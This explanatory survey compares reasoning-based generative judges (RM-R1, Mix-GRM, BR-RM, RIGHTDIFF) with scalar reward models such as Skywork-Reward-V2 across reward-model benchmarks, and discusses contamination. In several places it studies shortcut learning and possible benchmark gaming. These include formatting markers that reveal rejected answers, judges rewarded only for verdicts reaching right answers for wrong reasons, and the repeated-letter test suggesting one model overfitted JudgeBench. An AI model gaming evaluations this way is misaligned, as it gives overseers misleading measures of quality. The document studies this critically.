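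Wang and colleagues suspect that judges built on reasoning models give too much weight to correctness and too little to everything else. That fits the weak chat scores on RM-Bench, but it can't fully explain the results, because the reasoning judge also trailed the Bradley-Terry model on the pairs about factual accuracy, 84.0 to 91.5. Another possibility is that the models that answer without reasoning are better at reproducing these particular annotators' opinions, including about what counts as accurate.

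In December 2025, NVIDIA released a much larger judge, *Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM*, which scored 87.3 on RM-Bench and 87.4 on JudgeBench. It scored 96.9 on RM-Bench mathematics but 76.5 on chat, almost 10 points below the scalar model trained on the multilingual pairs in May.

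## Judges trained to reason: RM-R1 and its successors

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, May 2025) trains a judge to reason at length about each case before giving a verdict, as reasoning models do with mathematics problems. The resulting judge, one of the three published judges in NVIDIA's comparison, scored below the best scalar model of the time on RewardBench but far above it on RM-Bench.

### How RM-R1 learns to judge

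The training data consist of about 72,000 preference pairs, two-thirds of them in mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. Most come from the Skywork team's dataset. Chen, Li and colleagues left out one source, about 30 per cent of that dataset, because its rejected answers consistently contained a chat-formatting marker that its chosen answers lacked. A model trained on those pairs could learn to identify the rejected answer from the marker alone.

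Training begins with fine-tuning an ordinary Qwen2.5 model to reproduce judgments written by two other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote judgments for about 8,700 of the pairs and got roughly a quarter wrong, mostly on harder chat items. For each wrong judgment, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the judgment and the correct verdict, and o3 wrote a corrected version.

The prompt instructs the judge to classify each item as reasoning or chat. Reasoning items involve mathematics, code, specialist knowledge or multi-step inference. The judge solves these itself and then compares both answers with its own solution. Chat items include open-ended conversation, changes of style and safety questions. For these, the judge writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria specific to the item, and evaluates the answers against it.

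Reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs follows. The judge writes seven judgments of each pair, and each earns +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The training algorithm, called GRPO, compares each reward with the others for the same pair:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely. If five of the seven verdicts are right, the mean is 0.43 and the standard deviation 0.90, so each right judgment has an advantage of 0.63 and each wrong one −1.58. If all seven are right, or all seven wrong, every advantage is zero, so the judge learns only from pairs that it gets right some of the time.

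Chen, Li and colleagues also made a version without the imitation stage. It starts from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already taught to reason with 800,000 examples. The two 32-billion-parameter models are RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B (the Instruct version) and RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B (the DeepSeek version).

One of the paper's examples asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A just lists eleven symptoms, while answer B lists seven and explains them. A judge trained without the imitation stage based its rubric on relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity, and picked A. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight and picked B, the labelled winner, partly because A includes vision loss, which it called untypical of the disease. Writing a rubric led RM-R1 to consider accuracy but didn't give it the medical facts. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, and vision loss is a recognised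 complication.

### Behind on RewardBench, ahead on RM-Bench

The table compares both 32-billion-parameter versions with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the scalar model with the highest RewardBench score in the paper.

| Category | INF-ORM-70B (scalar) | RM-R1, Instruct version | RM-R1, DeepSeek version |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: Chat | 96.6 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| RewardBench: Chat Hard | 91.0 | 83.1 | 80.3 |
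| RewardBench: Safety | 93.6 | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| RewardBench: Reasoning | 99.1 | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| **RewardBench overall** | **95.1** | **91.4** | **90.9** |
| RM-Bench: Chat | 66.3 | 75.3 | 74.2 |
| RM-Bench: Maths | 65.6 | 80.2 | 91.8 |
| RM-Bench: Code | 56.8 | 66.8 | 74.1 |
| RM-Bench: Safety | 94.8 | 93.9 | 95.4 |
| **RM-Bench average** | **70.9** | **79.1** | **83.9** |

INF-ORM scores 99.1 in RewardBench's Reasoning category but 65.6 in mathematics and 56.8 in code on RM-Bench. A model that could reliably check calculations and programs should do well on both benchmarks. Contamination or the formatting clue in RewardBench's mathematics items may explain some of the difference.

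Almost two-thirds of INF-ORM's lead over the DeepSeek version on RewardBench comes from Chat Hard. A judge that reasons can still do well in that category, as J1-Llama-70B did with a score of 90.1.

On RM-Bench, the DeepSeek version's 13-point lead over INF-ORM comes mainly from mathematics and code. Hard comparisons, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, account for about four-fifths of the lead. The judge is ahead by 76.7 to 44.8 on these and by 85.4 to 76.1 on normal comparisons, but slightly behind on easy ones, by 89.5 to 91.8. A judge that has worked out the correct answer has less reason to rely on length or headings, so its advantage in mathematics and code may have the same cause as its advantage on hard comparisons.

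### What the training adds, and what the reasoning adds

Chen, Li and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested each version on RewardBench.

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, prompted | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
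| The same, with rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| The same, with rubrics and sorting | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Full method, with imitation first | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

The full method adds about nine points each in Chat Hard and Reasoning and five in Safety, but the Chat score falls by the equivalent of two items. The original model had little room to improve in Chat because it already got 95.8 per cent right.

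The RM-R1 paper calls reinforcement learning alone insufficient, but it accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points the judge gained on average. Telling the judge to sort the items by type and solve the reasoning problems before judging adds two points in Reasoning. Training it to imitate Claude and o3 mainly raises accuracy in Chat, which reinforcement learning had lowered by about three points. Their examples presumably showed the judge what a sensible rubric looks like, which it would struggle to discover from right-or-wrong rewards.

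These versions were all trained on preference labels that the original model was not trained on, so the table can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of training. To separate the two, the researchers used the same pairs to train judges that output only an answer.

| Training | Pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | All | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Imitation of written judgments, then answer only | All | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
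| RM-R1 (Instruct version) | All | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
| Answer only | 9,000 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Imitation of written judgments | 9,000 | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |

Reasoning makes almost no difference on RewardBench, but it adds 3.7 points on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. The judge in the second row helps rule out the explanation that RM-R1 gained simply by absorbing knowledge from Claude and o3. That judge was trained on the same written judgments and then trained to answer immediately, and it did little better than the ordinary answer-only judge. The later training may have erased some of what it had learned, but the result suggests that a judge has to write out its reasoning to benefit from it.

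The comparison with INF-ORM doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the scalar models were older and learned from other data. The answer-only judge scored 4.5 points higher than INF-ORM on RM-Bench without any written reasoning, so more than half of the Instruct version's 8.2-point lead must come from something else, such as the data, the starting model or the generative format. The scalar models' age and training data can't explain the remaining 3.7 points, because the Instruct version and the answer-only judge learned from the same pairs. The DeepSeek version scored another 4.8 points higher, but it has no answer-only counterpart, so it is unknown how much of that gain comes from reasoning at the time of judging.

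Chen, Li and colleagues didn't train a scalar model on their pairs either. NVIDIA's Bradley-Terry models, released in the same month, suggest how much better a newer scalar baseline would have done. The one trained on multilingual pairs scored 82.4 on RM-Bench, more than three points above RM-R1's Instruct version and 1.5 below its DeepSeek version. Skywork's second series of small scalar models soon did better still.

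### Why the gains differ by category

A judge can solve a mathematics problem itself and reject any solution that reaches a different answer, however well the solution reads. It has no such answer to check against when comparing friendly emails. It can list warmth, brevity and clarity as criteria, but it still has to decide how much each matters and whether each email has enough of it. More reasoning won't settle those questions if the judge is wrong about what people like. A scalar model trained on many human choices can learn directly how much each criterion matters.

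Other categories fall between these extremes. In Chat Hard, the judge can usually compare each answer with the exact wording of the request. In Safety, the judge needs a clear policy on which requests to refuse. Without one, it may settle on the wrong policy even if it reasons carefully.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) provide a way to test this account. They used Qwen3-4B as a prompted judge with its reasoning switched on or off. They also gave the non-reasoning mode either a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a rubric written for each RewardBench subset.

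| Qwen3-4B as a prompted judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| No reasoning, with a reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| No reasoning, with a rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |
| Reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

In the Reasoning category, a reference answer alone produced almost half of the improvement that reasoning did, while a rubric hardly helped. In Safety, the rubric raised the score by 11 points and reasoning by only 3.5. These results are consistent with judges needing a solution for mathematics and code and a policy for safety. The safety result probably overstates the value of rubrics, because the researchers wrote them for the benchmark's subsets and specified what counts as a correct refusal.

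Comparisons on other benchmarks agree. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen3 models on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, with reasoning switched on and off. Gains from reasoning were largest in mathematics and coding, but small in safety and knowledge, where accuracy sometimes fell. Reading individual judgments, they found that reasoning did harm when the judge considered things irrelevant to the request. *Multi-Crit* (2025) reports a similar pattern for judges that handle images as well as text, with larger gains on verifiable reasoning than on open-ended writing.

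The same account predicts how scalar models should fail. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that a Bradley-Terry model can't verify a mathematical answer, so it relies on proxies such as how detailed the solution is. INF-ORM's sharp drop in accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons is consistent with this. But the argument doesn't hold for scalar models in general, since NVIDIA's scored up to 84.5 in RM-Bench mathematics.

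### Mix-GRM: broad and deep reasoning

If chat and mathematics call for different kinds of reasoning, a judge trained in only one kind should do worse on the task that needs the other. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with Mix-GRM, a family of judges built on Qwen3-8B-Base.

The researchers prepared two kinds of written judgment. For broad reasoning, they sampled multiple judgments of the same pair of answers, split each into principles with separate verdicts, and merged the results into a longer list. For deep reasoning, a model first solved the task, then used its solution to assess the answers on at most three principles. The two kinds took similar amounts of computation, though the broad judgments were slightly longer.

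One judge learned only broad reasoning, and another learned only deep reasoning. A third, mixed judge learned broad reasoning on preference data and deep reasoning on items with a correct answer. All three first learned to imitate 9,000 judgments, then went through reinforcement learning on 21,000 pairs, which rewarded only the verdict. The table shows their average accuracy over the preference items and the correctness items of five benchmarks.

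| Judge | Preference, after imitation | Correctness, after imitation | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Broad only | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Deep only | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

After imitation, the broad judge is better on preference and the deep judge on correctness, as predicted. For example, when a user asked in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan, the deep judge focused on the history and chose a detailed answer in English, while the broad judge took the language into account and chose the answer in Japanese. On a chemistry question about which reaction is most likely, the broad judge rewarded the wrong answer for discussing every option, while the deep judge worked out the reaction and found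 the mistake.

After reinforcement learning, however, the deep judge matches the broad one on preference and stays 6.2 points ahead on correctness. The trade-off that Zhang, Wang and colleagues emphasise nearly disappears in their own results with further training. A judge that solves the task first can evidently still learn what people prefer.

The items labeled as preference also differ by source. After reinforcement learning, the deep judge leads by 5.5 points on those from RM-Bench but trails by 3.8 points on those from RMB. The RM-Bench items are presumably its chat items, whose wrong answers contain planted factual errors, so a judge that knows the subject can check for them.

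The mixed judge is best in both columns. Reinforcement learning raised the share of its judgments that used the kind of reasoning intended for the domain from 73 to 95 per cent, although the reward depended only on the verdict. A judge can therefore learn from right-or-wrong feedback to sort items by type more consistently, which RM-R1's prompt explicitly requires.

Results against a scalar model were also split. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 beat the mixed judge on RewardBench (93.9 to 91.8) and on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2 (79.7 to 77.5). The judge won on RM-Bench (82.7 to 72.4), RMB (80.1 to 74.4) and PPE (64.8 to 61.7). The paper's headline lead of 8.2 points over other open models is measured against the average of its seven baselines. The judge leads the best of them, this same scalar model from 2024, by 2.9 points.

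### BR-RM: a second look

In *Think Twice* (October 2025), Jiao, Zeng and colleagues proposed another way to direct a judge's reasoning. They argue that judges spread their attention over too many criteria and examine none of them properly. Their judge, BR-RM (for "branch and rethink"), works in two turns. In the first, it picks one to three criteria, such as logical reasoning or safety, from a fixed list and notes possible faults in each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers with those faults in mind and applies an order of priorities that depends on the task. For factual and technical questions, correctness comes first, then method, then presentation. For creative writing, the user's intent comes first.

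The 14-billion-parameter version, built on Qwen3-14B, scored 92.1 on RewardBench and 85.9 on RM-Bench, ahead of both 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1. Its category scores follow the familiar pattern:

| Benchmark | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 97.0 | 82.4 | 90.0 | 98.8 | – | – |
| RM-Bench | 77.3 | – | 93.7 | – | 92.6 | 79.8 |

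It scores higher than RM-R1 in chat on both benchmarks, but its 77.3 on RM-Bench is almost nine points below the score of NVIDIA's multilingual Bradley-Terry model.

Splitting the judgment into two turns explains little of the full method's 4.4-point lead over the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek version of RM-R1 on RM-Bench. When Jiao and colleagues merged both turns into one prompt and retrained the model, it still led by 3.7 points, scoring 85.2 on RM-Bench and 91.3 on RewardBench. The newer Qwen3 starting model and the addition of HelpSteer3 to the training data are more likely causes. Removing HelpSteer3 lowered the full model's RM-Bench score by 1.5 points, about twice as much as merging the turns did. Dropping the second turn's instructions altogether lowered it by 2.7 points, so the instructions help, but putting them in a separate turn adds little.

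Versions with three and four turns scored lower than the version with two. Jiao and colleagues suspect that repeated checking leads the judge to find errors that aren't there. As in the RM-R1 paper, the scalar models in their main comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and INF-ORM is the strongest of them.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

RM-R1, Mix-GRM and BR-RM all learn from rewards that don't depend on the quality of the reasoning. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) examined the consequences. Its judge lists the differences between two answers, marks each as material or immaterial, and builds its rubric from the material ones. Length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them.

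They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate such judgments, then compared two rewards. When they rewarded only the verdict, the RewardBench score rose from 84.2 to 85.4, but the RM-Bench score fell from 73.5 to 71.8. The share of correct verdicts that lacked adequate supporting evidence almost doubled, from 11.5 to 21.6 per cent. The judge had apparently learned shortcuts that work on RewardBench but fail when the better-styled answer is the wrong one.

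Their alternative multiplies the reward for the verdict (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) by the proportion of a reference list of reasons that the judge cites. A correct verdict that cites half the reasons therefore gets 0.5. This reward raised the RewardBench score to 86.1 and the RM-Bench score to 76.1, and cut unsupported verdicts to 5.1 per cent.

Rewarding only the verdict doesn't always do this damage. It raised RM-R1's score on RM-Bench from 76.3 after imitation to 79.1. Chen, Huang and colleagues describe their judge as better than all open reward models, but their comparison omits BR-RM. The 8-billion-parameter BR-RM, which also started from Qwen3-8B and learned from verdict rewards and a format check, had scored 91.0 on RewardBench and 85.0 on RM-Bench a year earlier.

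## Skywork-Reward-V2: a small scalar model that outscored the judges

The scalar models that RM-R1 and BR-RM beat were mostly from 2024. In July 2025, Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI released Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of eight scalar models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. Yet the 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored 92.8 on RM-Bench, almost nine points more than RM-R1's DeepSeek version, which is four times its size.

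Liu and colleagues attribute the model's scores to its training data, 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. If they are right, much of the judges' earlier lead may have come from the poor data used to train older scalar models. Alternatively, contamination may have inflated the scores.

### Where the labels came from

The pool combines public datasets from more than 40 sources. Language models wrote prompts or answers for over 99 per cent of the pairs. Liu and colleagues selected and relabelled the data in two stages, and human annotators took part only in the first.

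Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project for about nine months. Together they labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, or roughly 100,000 in total, which is less than 0.5% of the final training set. They could consult search engines and language models but had to make the final decisions themselves.

The researchers used these human labels to guide a much larger amount of machine labelling. In each of eight rounds, they trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on human-labelled ones. They then fetched unlabelled pairs similar to each test pair. If the model had ranked the test pair wrongly, they fetched eight. If it had ranked the pair correctly, they fetched 8(1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave to the labelled winner. A probability of 0.6 therefore brought in four new pairs and a probability of 0.95 only one, so most of the new data resembled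 the pairs the model had ranked wrongly.

A group of language models then judged the new pairs. Each prompt included up to eight similar pairs with human labels as examples. The researchers combined several verdicts from each model, then combined the results across models.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs. A pair kept its existing label if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it. Otherwise, the language models judged the pair. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check. An experimental version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, called 40M, was also trained on some of the 14 million rejected pairs, with their labels reversed.

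Liu and colleagues put all the pairs that originally had human labels into the first stage, so the second stage began with pairs labeled by automatic methods, often other language models. The scalar models therefore learned partly from generative judges. Training on such labels teaches a scalar model to reproduce in one pass the verdicts that judges reached by writing text.

However, the judges were much less effective without human guidance. In the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. After eight rounds, the method with human guidance had reached 83.0, compared with 74.5 for a version without it.

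### Results against the judges

The table gives the scores Liu and colleagues report. EvalPlanner is a reasoning judge that plans its evaluation before carrying it out. The last row combines the verdicts of all the language models the paper lists as labellers.

| Model | Design | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | Scalar | 92.8 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 83.4 |
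| The same, 40M version | Scalar | 96.0 | 83.4 | 79.8 | 87.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 82.6 | 73.4 | 70.6 | 75.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 75.4 | 70.2 | 64.2 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 73.1 | 59.8 | 67.7 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 74.5 | 64.8 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| EvalPlanner, Llama 70B | Reasoning judge | 82.1 | 56.6 | – | – |
| J1-Llama-70B | Reasoning judge | 82.7 | 60.0 | 66.3 | 72.9 |
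| RM-R1, DeepSeek version, 32B | Reasoning judge | 83.9 | – | – | – |
| Labelling judges combined | Prompted judges | 89.0 | 87.8 | 75.7 | 89.6 |

The Llama model beats every single judge in the table on every benchmark they share. On RM-Bench it leads RM-R1 by 97.0 to 89.5 on easy comparisons, 95.0 to 85.4 on normal ones and 86.5 to 76.7 on hard ones. Skywork's RM-Bench figures may be slightly high, since INF-ORM scores 75.4 in them and 70.9 in the RM-R1 paper, but that 4.5-point difference is about half the Llama model's average lead over RM-R1.

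The combined judges outscore even the 40M version on JudgeBench and PPE correctness, where the labels depend on which answer is correct. The 40M version scores higher on the other five benchmarks in the paper. The judges that labelled the training data were probably weaker than this combination, since the paper's list of judges includes GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which came out in August 2025, a month after the reward models.

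Reasoning models also still score higher on parts of JudgeBench. The last column is calculated from the category scores and weights items equally, unlike the 80.0 and 83.4 above.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| The same, 40M version | 79.9 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 85.7 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
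| o1-preview | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| o3-mini (high) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 80.9 |

The standard Llama model leads o3-mini (high) by 9 points in knowledge but trails it by 14 in reasoning and 21 in coding. The knowledge lead is surprising for a model of this size, because reward training can teach only a limited number of facts. Liu and colleagues suggest that the sheer volume of their data supplied some facts, though they were explaining a similar gain in factuality on RewardBench 2.

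Skywork-Reward-V2 still scored well against newer judges. In *Skill-RM* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 85.6 on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 77.2 for the reasoning judge RRM-32B. In December 2025, NVIDIA's 235-billion-parameter judge surpassed it on JudgeBench, with a score of 87.4, but not on RM-Bench.

### How much better data could explain

To measure the effect of the data, Liu and colleagues trained scalar models in the same way on about 40 existing preference datasets. The best of these averaged 69.4 over the seven benchmarks, and a model trained on all the datasets combined averaged 68.9, compared with 85.8 for the standard Llama model. The baselines seem fair, because the model trained on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 scored 70.4 on RM-Bench and 62.7 on JudgeBench, close to the 71.4 and 62.9 of NVIDIA's own 8-billion-parameter scalar model.

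Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs produced almost no improvement, but about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to pass the previous best open model, which had 70 billion.

A comparison across two papers gives a similar result. Gemma-2-9B scored 86.1 on RM-Bench after training on Skywork's new data. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the same starting model scored 66.9 after training on Skywork's much smaller 2024 dataset. The training setups may have differed in other ways, but the 19-point gap is much larger than the judge's 4.2-point lead over the scalar model on RM-Bench in NVIDIA's comparison, where both designs learned from HelpSteer3.

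Part of the improvement may come from training on pairs like those in the benchmarks. The annotators prioritized pairs with an objective, uncontroversial winner, and benchmark designers look for such pairs too. A model trained on them does learn to judge them, but its scores may overstate how well it judges responses to requests on which people disagree.

### Zhilin Wang's doubts

Within days of the release, Zhilin Wang asked in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025) whether the scores were too good to be true. Wang led NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 and RLBFF papers, and is therefore both an expert and a competitor. Skywork had not released the training data and had no plans to, so outsiders could not check it for benchmark items.

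Wang also found it implausible that one model should make large gains on all seven benchmarks, since some of them barely correlate with each other. In Skywork's own analysis, the correlation between the PPE votes and RewardBench 2 was 0.03. However, Liu and colleagues point out that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a starting model or very similar data, so correlations among existing models may not hold for a model trained on much broader data.

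The PPE votes give a more specific reason for doubt. Cleaner training data can't make individual voters more predictable, and Lambert and colleagues estimate that accuracy on older human preference data tops out at 60 to 70 per cent. In Skywork's own tests, a model trained on 100,000 votes from the same website scored 69.4, while the 40M version scored 79.8. The estimate isn't a strict limit for these votes, but a ten-point gain over training on the same kind of vote needs an explanation.

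Another doubt is how much the scores depend on the starting model. Wang compares Llama 3.1 8B with the newer Qwen3 8B, "trained on the exact same preference data", and finds Llama ahead by 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench. Wang suggests that Llama may have already seen related material, which the preference data then reinforced. But Wang's figures are for the 40M version of the Llama model, which had extra training data. With the same data, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6 points. These are still large for two models of equal size, but Gemma-2-9B scores between the two, with 86.1 on RM-Bench and 77.9 on JudgeBench, so high scores are not unique to Llama.

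### Removing the repeated letters

Wang devised a test that needs no access to the training data. JudgeBench's knowledge questions are multiple-choice, and each prompt ends with an instruction to write the chosen letter five times, such as "KKKKK". The string only makes the answer easier to extract automatically. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. Each answer still stated its choice elsewhere, so a model that judges the content should score about the same.

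| Skywork model | Original | Letters removed | Drop in points | Net items lost, of 154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 8B, 40M version | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 | 21 |
| V2, Llama 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 | 7 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 | 9 |
| First series, Llama 8B, v0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 | 8 |
| First series, Llama 8B, v0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 | 9 |

All five models lost accuracy, but the 40M version lost more than twice as many points as any other. It fell below the standard Llama model, losing its advantage from the extra training pairs. Wang concludes that the 40M version overfitted to the format of these questions and describes this as "possibly (but not definitively)" a case of gaming the benchmark.

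The older models help show how large a drop is normal. Skywork assembled the v0.1 training set by September 2024, a month before JudgeBench came out, so training on JudgeBench items is very unlikely to explain the 5.5-point drop. Removing the repeated letters may simply make the chosen option harder to identify, because a scalar model computes its score from the end of the text, where those letters were.

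Only the 40M version's additional loss therefore needs a separate explanation. It lost 14 more items than the standard Llama model, a difference of at most 2.6 standard errors, and less if some items moved in the other direction. The size of the effect also depends on the measure. The 40M version lost 45 per cent of its margin over chance, compared with 19 per cent for the standard model and 60 to 65 per cent for the two older models.

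Even if the extra loss is real, it doesn't establish that JudgeBench items were in the training data, because other data with the same instruction could teach a model to rely on the repeated letters. The test also doesn't cover the other JudgeBench categories or any other benchmark. It gives no sign of unusual overfitting in the standard Llama model, which had the smallest drop of the five. That model's 70.1 without the letters is still higher than o3-mini's 67.5 on the original questions. But the 40M version's lead in knowledge shouldn't count as evidence for scalar models.

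### An earlier overlap, and Skywork's later checks

Skywork had faced a contamination problem before. It used its first preference dataset, from September 2024, to train the top model on RewardBench. Nathan Lambert, the benchmark's lead author, then found that some training prompts overlapped with the test. The overlapping prompts came from Magpie, a synthetic dataset, and Lambert thought Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the same prompts. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs, about 6 per cent of the dataset, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), and released the rest as v0.2.

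Wang takes the episode as a sign that the Skywork team knows how to choose data that suits a popular benchmark. But the overlap evidently wasn't what put Skywork's models on top, because their scores rose after the overlap was removed. In Skywork's results, the Llama model went from 92.5 to 93.1 on RewardBench and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 93.8 to 94.3.

For the second series, Liu and colleagues removed any training pair that shared a run of 13 tokens (words or word pieces) with a benchmark prompt. Wang objected that such a filter misses paraphrases and multiple-choice questions with reordered options. Skywork doesn't seem to have replied to Wang directly, but a later version of its paper describes a stricter check. The researchers searched both prompts and answers for matches as short as five tokens, then used a language model to discard coincidental ones. They found no further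 contamination. This check catches more partial copies but could still miss a thorough paraphrase.

The later version also reports a test on human preference data that Skywork had not published. The Llama model matched the human labels 81.2 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 74.3 per cent. Public benchmark data can't have inflated this result, but if the labels came from the same annotators or followed the same guidelines as the training data, they would favour Skywork's model. The paper was accepted at ICLR 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

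No independent audit of the training data seems to have followed, and researchers still disagree about whether to use the model as a baseline. NVIDIA's RLBFF paper (Wang et al.), published two months after the doubts were raised, claims top performance on RM-Bench with a score of 86.2 but leaves Skywork-Reward-V2 out of its baselines. *One Bias After Another* (2026), by contrast, describes Skywork's Llama model as the leader on RewardBench 2.

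### Results on benchmarks published later

Benchmarks released after July 2025 are a better test, at least where their items are new. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can match an answer's style to the request. One item has four definitions of armed robbery, including a terse, formal one that suits a request for a precise legal definition and a casual one that suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

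Skywork's Qwen3 model was right on 70.0 per cent of RMGAP pairs and its Llama model on 68.0, although the Llama model usually leads. The best prompted judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that ranked all four answers at once, scored 69.8. When Zhou and Li reworded the requests without changing their meaning, Skywork's scalar Qwen3 model kept exactly the same ranking of the four answers for 58 per cent of items, compared with 16 per cent for the much larger judge.

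*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge long answers. Skywork's Llama 8B model scored 71.5, below Skywork's 3B model (74.9) and GPT-4.1 (74.6). In mathematical reasoning, the 8B model scored 71.7, against 90.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper also gives the 8B model 74.5 on RewardBench 2, while Skywork reports 84.1. If Huang and colleagues ran the model differently, its long-form score may be too low as well.

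The new Llama model leads its 2024 predecessor from Skywork's first series by only 3.3 points on each of these two benchmarks, compared with an average of about 16 points across the seven older ones. Contamination could explain the difference, but so could subject matter, since Skywork's curation did not specifically target style matching or judging very long texts.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs in which superficial features point to the wrong answer. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Skywork's Llama model on these pairs, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as a prompted judge and the 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1.

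| Category | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | GPT-5.4 | RM-R1, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 63.0 | 53.1 | 43.1 |
| Instruction following | 69.4 | 66.1 | 39.5 |
| STEM | 58.0 | 69.6 | 50.4 |
| Code | 52.0 | 64.9 | 47.2 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 56.3 | 53.8 |
| **Overall** | **61.0** | **61.1** | **46.0** |

An 8-billion-parameter scalar model from 2025 thus matched a much newer general-purpose model overall. It led by 10 points in chat and 21 in safety but trailed by 12 in STEM and 13 in code, where it was close to chance. Its strong code scores on older benchmarks did not carry over to pairs chosen to mislead.

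*Rubricon* (2026) notes that RubricBench takes its pairs from existing sources such as HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2. If the Llama model had memorised large parts of PPE and RewardBench 2, it should have scored well on the pairs from those sources, however misleading they looked. Its low score of 61.0 is some evidence against memorisation on that scale, but without separate scores for each source it can't rule out smaller-scale contamination.

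## Prompted frontier models against trained scalar models on RewardBench 2

Skywork's Llama model also leads the table of top models in the RewardBench 2 paper, ahead of several much larger general-purpose models, which Malik and colleagues tested as prompted judges. The table below compares two of these judges with two scalar models and with LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B, which Contextual AI trained as a judge to score answers against short written criteria. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

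| Category | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B (scalar) | INF-ORM-70B (scalar) | LMUnit-72B (trained judge) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted judge) | Claude Opus 4 (prompted judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 74.1 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 66.3 | 41.9 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 96.4 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
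| Focus | 98.4 | 90.3 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
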